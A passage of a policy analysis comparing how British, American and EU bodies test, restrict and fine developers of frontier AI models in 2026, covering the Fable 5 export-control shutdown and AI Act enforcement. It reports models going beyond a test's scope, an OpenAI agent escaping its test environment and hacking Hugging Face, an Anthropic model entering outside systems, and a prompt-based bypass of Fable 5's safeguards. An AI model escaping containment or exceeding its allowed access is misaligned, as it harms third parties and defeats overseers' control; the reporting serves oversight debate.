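Voluntary access was quick to set up. AISI opened in November 2023, and by its progress report of 5 February 2024 it had begun testing models before release. Parliament could hardly have passed a law in three months, and a law drafted then might have specified the wrong tests. AISI started with question sets and has since moved on to simulated networks and companies' internal monitors, which required no change in the law.

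Cooperation can also give a tester more access to a company than a legal order would. In 2025 the AI Security Institute examined a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what its developers intend. An inspector with a warrant might get only the documents and access it lists, as interpreted narrowly by the company's lawyers. A useful test also requires the developer's engineers to explain how the model works best, which tools suit it and where it has behaved oddly, and they are likely to say more to a tester who cannot fine their employer.

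AISI and developers have to be frank with each other, and after the July incident AISI and OpenAI seem to have been. Within a week of noticing the problem, AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI then promised to bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to work on safer testing. If AISI had been OpenAI's regulator, both might have consulted lawyers before talking to each other.

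These are good reasons to keep a cooperative relationship, but weaker reasons to rely on it alone. Cooperation works best with developers that want to be tested, and a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay away. The argument from depth also doesn't help when there is no access at all, as with Mythos 5.1. A law could guarantee a basic level of access and leave the rest to agreement. The main risk is that companies would then offer only the legal minimum. AISI's record is no evidence of whether they would, because the institute has never had a legal minimum.

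Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access by having it help set testing requirements for AI used in critical national infrastructure, such as power and water. Britain's accreditation service could then certify private firms to check models against those requirements. Developers that wanted to sell to infrastructure operators would have a commercial incentive to fix the problems testers found, and a foreign government could not easily remove that incentive by making a request. However, most checks would come after a model's release, and ministers would first have to widen AISI's remit beyond security research.

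## Who can hold back a model in the United States?

The American testing centre has no more power to stop a release than the British one. But in June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter that forced it to take two models off the market worldwide, three days after their release. He used export control law, which normally governs sales of goods and technology abroad. Since then, American developers have had good reason to consult the government before releasing their strongest models, although no federal law requires it.

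### What the testing centre may do

CAISSI, called CAISI until September 2026, is developers' main contact in the federal government for testing. By May 2026 it had testing agreements with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

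The centre also assesses foreign models, for instance by looking for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control a system. It has a separate agreement with the General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's buying, to support evaluations at the point of purchase. A developer could lose a sale because of a bad result, but the buyer would make that decision, and the model would stay available to everyone else.

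NIST says one aim of the agreements is "driving voluntary product improvements". The centre's published list of tasks does not include ordering a developer to delay, change or withdraw anything.

The centre doesn't fully control its own publications either. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put a new executive order into effect (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to two White House officials. Budd (2026) asked them to let the centre publish where possible, because its reports help American researchers and had exposed security flaws in Chinese models. The centre did publish again that summer, at least on Chinese models. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June. The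 centre cannot order a developer to delay a model, but its reports can embarrass the developer, so a pause in publishing takes away much of its influence.

Budd wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had invited both men in about April to help manage the centre. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. The move might bring alarming test results to decision-makers sooner, but it might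 also make it harder to publish results that the White House dislikes.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its third section, on the release of frontier models, gave the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, 60 days to develop classified tests of advanced cyber abilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes that determination after consulting several other officials. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* interprets this as including the final decision on whether a particular model crosses the threshold.

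Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI. The Commerce Department takes part only as one of the offices the three agencies must consult.

The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order requires protections for the developer's secrets during this period.

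The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. If a developer plans to give a model to selected security firms on 1 September and to everyone on 15 September, the government could have it from 2 August, more than six weeks before the public. AISI had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The order doesn't specify what happens if the tests go badly. It gives no official the power to delay a release, and it sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below it.

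Under the section's final clause, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause only stops officials from using that section to create a licence. A later part of the order preserves any authority that departments already have under other laws (Federal Register). Lutnick used one of those laws ten days after the signing.

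Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, argued that even the order's process is only partly voluntary. A developer can refuse to hand over a model, but the NSA can label it "covered" without the developer's consent, through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", as Breaking Defense (2026) quoted him. The order attaches no duties to the label, but it could still matter a good deal because officials with other powers can use it to identify which models to watch.

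The agencies finished roughly on time. On 3 August a White House official said the details of the tests were final, but did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests the next day. By 9 September a coalition from the left and the right was asking for the framework to be published, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It is unclear whether the White House has released it since.

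### Three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A Fable 5 user who got past all the safeguards would have had much the same abilities.

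Researchers at Amazon, which also offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the findings. Administration officials maintain that Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

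On Friday 12 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a Commerce Department licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

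Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once. It received the letter on Friday afternoon and switched both models off for everyone the same day, including Americans (Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*). The government could not shut the models down itself and relied on a legal threat to make Anthropic's staff do it. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* called this the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

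On 26 June Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained switched off. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

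The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day after a 19-day absence. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### What Anthropic did to get its models back

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

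If CAISSI thought so highly of the old safeguards, the case for the ban looks weaker, because those same safeguards had alarmed the government. Anthropic also gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the shutdown denied attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere.

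Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion. A bypass that works on easy tasks can also lead to a more serious one. But Lutnick's first letter gave no technical reasons that anyone could compare with Anthropic's tests.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, answered questions about the evidence at a House hearing. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained to the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm this and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this work belongs elsewhere in the department and named CAISSI (S&P Global, 2026). His answer does not make clear whether CAISSI had examined Fable 5 before 12 June. If it had, this would be the clearest case so far of a government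 test leading to an order.

The terms of the models' return are also vague. Lutnick wrote in his second letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. Anthropic's post was more specific. Anthropic said that when a new model advances abilities that matter to national security, it will give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help them. It also said it will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication, set aside computing power for government testing and research, and work with the government and competitors towards a voluntary industry standard.

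Anthropic announced these promises on the day the controls ended. It didn't call them conditions for lifting the controls, and it had already been working with government testers for nearly two years. But it offered some of the government's new access while a regulator was holding back its main product, so that access is voluntary only in a limited sense.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly often to control sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters are quick to issue, and Kessler told the House committee that they do not need formal approval from the State, Defense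 and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He said no such review took place in this case.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds cited in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

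Neither is likely to cover ordinary use of a chatbot. Under the export rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The government's argument therefore depends on whether a conversation with Fable 5 releases the technology behind it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because the user sees the model's answers but never its trained parameters, design or source code.

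The Commerce Department also advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and companies have relied on this since. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access. Mayer Brown notes that there would be little need for the bill if the department already had that authority.

The government could reply that heavy use of a model can give away the technology. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. With a lot of work, an engineer can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States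 as an export. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make that an export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model one.

Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology if they contain information necessary for making some other controlled item. This avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such item.

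Another difficulty is that the regulation on military intelligence concerns a limited set of countries, but Lutnick's letter applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented. Members of the House also asked whether the department had followed the notice procedure that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

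On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. The government lifted the controls one week later. Even if the legal theory behind them was wrong, the controls had already kept Fable 5 off the market for most of June.

### OpenAI waits without a letter

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had previously shown the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the rollout to vetted partners. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. According to Axios, OpenAI also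 said the government's reviews were not sustainable.

OpenAI's main American competitor had already lost its best product for two weeks, so OpenAI could hardly have treated the request as an ordinary favour, though it may also have had its own reasons for a careful launch. In September, a similar request was enough to interrupt AISI's early access to American models.

A request has advantages over a letter for a government that wants a delay. It gives customers no legal theory to challenge in court, and the developer announces the restriction itself. But outsiders cannot easily tell what officials asked for or how free the company was to refuse.

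### The Pentagon as a customer

The government can also put pressure on a developer through what it buys. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's October 2026 article *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

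The government made the designation under two laws, and courts have disagreed about it. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

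The designation did not take any model off the public market, and Anthropic released Fable 5 four months later. The dispute began over Anthropic's insistence on limits to how customers could use its model, not over a dangerous test result. By penalising the company for this, the Pentagon did close to the opposite of what a safety institute would want. The government's positions are also hard to reconcile. In court it treated Anthropic's control over its models as a danger, but in June it had relied on that control to get Fable 5 switched off.

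Federal agencies could use their buying power to promote safety by refusing to purchase models that failed a test, and CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration might lead to such a policy. The policy would work best on companies that want government contracts, since a developer with a billion ordinary users could decide to do without them.

### Is this licensing without a law?

Critics argue that the United States now licenses frontier models without a statute, published criteria or a proper appeal. For 19 days in June this was almost true of Fable 5, because Anthropic needed a licence that the Commerce Department could refuse. Since then, developers have been free to release a model without asking permission. But they could still lose the product three days after release, and asking first is the obvious way to reduce that risk.

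Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler what would compel the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that companies now knew it could use them on anyone who ignored the June order's process. So companies can be penalized for staying out of the voluntary framework, even though the executive order itself contains no penalty.

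The administration has a serious security argument. A complete bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public one of the strongest hacking tools in existence. On 12 June officials may not have known how limited the reported bypass was, and writing a regulation takes months. The general worry also proved reasonable when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed, in the days before the framework was finished, that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems.

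Secrecy also has some justification. A developer can't train a model to do well on a test it has never seen, and classifying a benchmark keeps foreign governments from learning which attacks the NSA fears most. These are reasons to keep the test questions secret, but the government could still publish which models must be tested, who evaluates them and what happens to a model that fails. The Federation of American Scientists makes a related argument in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that trust should rest on verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions.

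On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that the government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, but it objected to how Lutnick had used his authority. In Congress, the Democrat Gregory Meeks criticised the growing use of private letters to single companies in place of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

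Without published criteria, outsiders cannot easily rule out favouritism. Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. The government also restrained OpenAI two weeks later, which weakens that suspicion. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got a threat of prosecution after its own. The difference may reflect the Amazon report, the fact that Fable 5 was already on sale, or politics.

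Secret rules also favour large companies. Officials briefed the biggest developers on the framework, but a small firm or an open-source project may not know whether its next model is near the threshold. It also has fewer lawyers and less money to survive a sudden shutdown.

A developer can go to court, but courts are slow compared with how quickly developers replace their models. The appeals court ruled on the Pentagon's designation seven months after it was made, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5. A company that won its case after seven months would probably have already replaced the model it was defending. It makes more sense to negotiate, as Anthropic did, and the government then never has to prove that its order was lawful.

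The security case justifies an emergency power to stop a release for a few weeks. It does much less to justify how the administration used that power in June, because officials could have acted just as fast while giving Anthropic their reasons and setting a date for review. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the "chaotic" ban might preview how the administration will regulate AI. The framework may have made the process more orderly since then, but few people outside the government and the largest companies had seen it by September.

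Lutnick's method also works only if American officials can threaten the developer and the developer can still switch its model off. Kimi K2.7, which matched Fable 5 on the tasks in Amazon's report, comes from a Chinese company that has little reason to obey a letter from the Commerce Department.

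## What can the EU AI Office compel?

The European Commission has legal powers that the British and American testing centres lack. Since 2 August 2026 it can require a developer to answer questions, open a model to testers, reduce a risk or take the model off the European market, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The EU AI Office does most of the work of exercising these powers. By early December the only public use of them was to demand information.

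### Which models carry the strictest duties

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. Each company must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for possible large-scale harm across the EU. The Act as passed in 2024 presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also classify other models as having systemic risk based on their abilities, their number of users or the tools they can access.

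The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The European duties cover more risks than the American threshold for covered frontier models, which concerns only cyber abilities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

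The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice spells out how to meet them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A developer outside the code has the same legal duties but must find its own way to show it meets them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and ask other developers more questions.

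The code is firmer than the safety frameworks AISI has to rely on because it rests on legal duties. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause, which no law required it to keep. If it left the code, it would still have to meet its duties under the Act.

Companies that put models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply with the AI Act. Developers replace their best models within months, so the later deadline mostly benefits companies still selling older ones.

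### Questions first, then access

The European Commission's amended text of *Article 91* lets officials demand the documents a developer is already required to keep, plus any other information they need to judge whether the developer complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. A developer's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

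Several groups can bring a problem to the AI Office's attention. Its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can ask the Office to request information from a developer. Businesses that build on a model can file a complaint, and people who work with developers can use a confidential whistleblower tool.

If a provider's answers are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The Commission can then request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

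Under the European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026), that access can include everything the developer's own employees can use, as well as the trained parameters and the servers that host the model. The Commission can demand enough speed to run its tests properly. It can also make the developer switch off logs of the testers' activity, so the developer can't use them to prepare its next model for the same tests.

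On paper, the AI Office can set both the kind of access and the deadline for providing it, while AISI has to negotiate both.

Such deep access creates a security risk, because anyone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards. The rules require access to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and outside experts must keep their systems secure and protect confidential information. The Commission could reduce the risk further by testing the model on the developer's servers.

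### Measures, up to a recall

*Article 93* lets the Commission require a developer, "where necessary and appropriate", to comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For AI systems, withdrawal under the Act means stopping further supply, and recall also means disabling what customers already have. Neither measure works well for a model that people have downloaded.

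The first kind of measure covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of a European representative, but not Article 55, which contains the duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission therefore can't use it to tell a developer to assess a dangerous model more thoroughly. It can order better safeguards only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The power to restrict or withdraw a model has no such condition, but this is the harshest measure and would be hard to justify without a test.

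A developer can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies often promise to change their conduct to avoid a formal finding against them. This could be very useful to a testing body, because a company could no longer drop its promises.

The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The Commission would depend on the developer's engineers to carry out a withdrawal, as the US government depended on Anthropic's engineers with Fable 5.

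### Could the Commission stop a launch?

The AI Act has no general requirement that models be approved before release. A developer must notify the European Commission when it knows it is developing a systemic-risk model and must assess the risks, but it can then launch without waiting for a reply. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* overstates the law when it describes the EU as demanding "pre-release review".

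The Commission's closest power to a veto comes from the July procedural rules. In urgent cases that risk serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this without opening formal proceedings, but it needs a "prima facie" finding, meaning evidence that on its face shows a breach of the Act.

In the hypothetical launch on 20 March, the Commission would need more than the tester's finding to issue an interim order. It would also need evidence that the developer had broken a duty, for example by planning to launch with safeguards too weak to reduce the risk. An older EU regulation on product checks normally gives the developer at least ten working days to be heard before the Commission takes a measure. That period would run past the launch date, but the Commission can shorten or skip the hearing if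 the matter is urgent enough.

Lawyers may also challenge the Commission's power to issue interim orders, because it appears in the Commission's own procedural rules and the Act's list of measures does not include such orders. Disobeying an interim order is also not explicitly one of the four grounds for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to fine the developer for the underlying breach instead.

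### What the fine is worth

*Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, refusing information or supplying false or incomplete answers, failing to carry out a measure, or refusing access to a model. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine in each case is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. The 3% limit applies to developers with turnover above €500 million.

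| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum fine in days of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million | 137 |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 11 |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | 11 |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion | 11 |

The company in the last row is roughly the size of Alphabet, Google's parent company, for which Christoph puts the maximum fine at more than €9 billion. The €15 million floor could ruin a small developer, because it is more than a third of a €40 million turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a small company is unlikely to face the full sum. A company with a turnover above €500 million can be fined at most about 11 days of revenue.

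Whether the maximum fine is enough to secure compliance depends on how much complying would cost the developer. Suppose the developer with €50 billion in turnover expects a new model to raise its worldwide revenue by a fifth. Delaying the model worldwide would cost it about €830 million in sales a month, so the maximum fine equals the sales lost in a little under two months. But the Commission can only keep the model out of Europe. If the company makes a fifth of its sales there, a European delay would cost it about €170 million a month, and the maximum fine equals nine months of lost sales.

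On those numbers, a company certain to pay the maximum fine should accept a short European delay instead. A company with only a one-in-three chance of paying it, by its own estimate, would compare the delay with an expected fine of €500 million, or about three months of lost European sales. Lost sales overstate the damage from a delay, because a company that sells less also spends less on running its model, while a fine comes straight out of profit. But customers who switch to a rival during the delay may never return.

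Fining a developer is also slow. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can see the evidence in the file. The developer can then challenge a fine at the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission generally has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them. Such payments normally grow with each day of disobedience, so they would put more pressure on a company in a hurry.

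### Why refusal alone is punishable

The Commission doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous before fining its developer for withholding information or access. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that "blocking a model evaluation is finable on its own".

The Commission can punish a developer that refuses access to its model, and it doesn't have to prove first that the model is dangerous. If it did, the developer would have an advantage, because it would hold most of the evidence and could prevent the proof from being produced. Punishing the refusal removes much of that advantage. It also lets the Commission act without deciding how much evidence should block a release, which is much harder than determining whether a developer gave access by the deadline.

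The dispute over access to Claude Mythos arose before the Commission had this power. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was still under pressure to provide Mythos. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission would make sure it got access if needed once the powers began in August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told the European Parliament that access would then "become mandatory" where necessary (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Anthropic agreed in June to share the model, after months of requests. The approaching deadline may have contributed, though the company could have had other reasons.

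### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and a developer discuss how the developer meets its duties. It started these before it had any power to punish. The Commission calls them its "first tool of choice" and said that in this respect "nothing changes in August". It would use formal powers if a dialogue was not enough.

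Dialogue suits a small regulator in a fast-moving field, because a developer may fix a problem in days. But outsiders can't see what a company has promised or whether it kept its word. Christoph warns that if the talks produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the AI Office doesn't want a confrontation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI is the EU's abbreviation for general-purpose AI). Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes that the requests were less simple than the title suggests. In EU competition cases, a company can be fined for answering a "simple request" falsely, but not for leaving it unanswered. The AI Act makes no exception for unanswered requests.

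More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The requests covered safety, security and training. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. Some developers got none, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

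The summer's security incidents were a more serious test. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies told the Commission before the news became public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

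Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). AISI could only have used the documents it was given or asked for more.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

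Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the tests. A reasonable counterargument is that developers must notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model while they are still developing it, so at least one duty begins before release. It would also be harder to exempt an incident that involved a model already on the market. If the exemption does apply, the AI Office could in future cases have strong powers over a model on the market but very weak powers over the test in which it first broke out.

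By early December the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, any measure under Article 93 or any fine against a developer of general-purpose models, nor had it announced the formal proceedings that can lead to a fine. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to check developers' declarations about their computing use and test results.

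Four months is too short to call this a failure. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and then against several other companies, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Platforms still took the law more seriously once investigations began. However, a case at that pace could end with a fine over a frontier model that nobody uses any more.

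### Who would do the testing?

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July. Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Those 72 people amount to about two for each company that received a request in August. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a report that Christoph cites.

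The AI Office's safety team is well under half the size of AISI's technical staff, and testing models is only part of its job. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, another campaign group, told Soares that the AI Office should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems sensible for evaluations, which take far more expert time than reading documents. Small developers would get less attention, but few of them train models with systemic risk.

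The AI Office can bring in outside experts, but they are also scarce. The Commission must consider whether an expert has shared staff, ownership or other ties with a developer, including any contract in at least the previous 12 months. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research get much of their experience from working with developers. A strict reading of the rule could exclude some of the people who know frontier models best, while a loose one would let a developer's recent contractor evaluate that developer's model. The Commission can also directly appoint members of its Scientific Panel, who include Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research.

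### Pressure from Washington

The Commission makes the final decisions on fines and orders, so politicians who also have to deal with the American government decide whether to punish an American developer. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, Soares reports, and threatened it with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke a similar reaction. The Commission still sent its AI requests a few weeks later, but requests for information provoke much less anger than fines.

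If American officials asked a developer to withhold a model from the AI Office, as they did with AISI in September, the developer could object that European law would expose it to a fine for refusing a formal request for access. This objection would carry less weight against an order like Lutnick's in June, under which Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties by letting the AI Office's European staff use Fable 5 without an American licence. A company forced to choose between criminal penalties and a fine would probably pay the fine.

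A developer can also avoid much of the Act by not offering a model in Europe. The Commission would not tell the German technology site heise which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen, so outsiders can't easily check where the Commission's authority applies. Withholding a model would lose the company its European customers and leave European firms unable to use the model to defend their networks, though people elsewhere could still use it to attack them.

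## Which other laws bind developers, and who enforces them?

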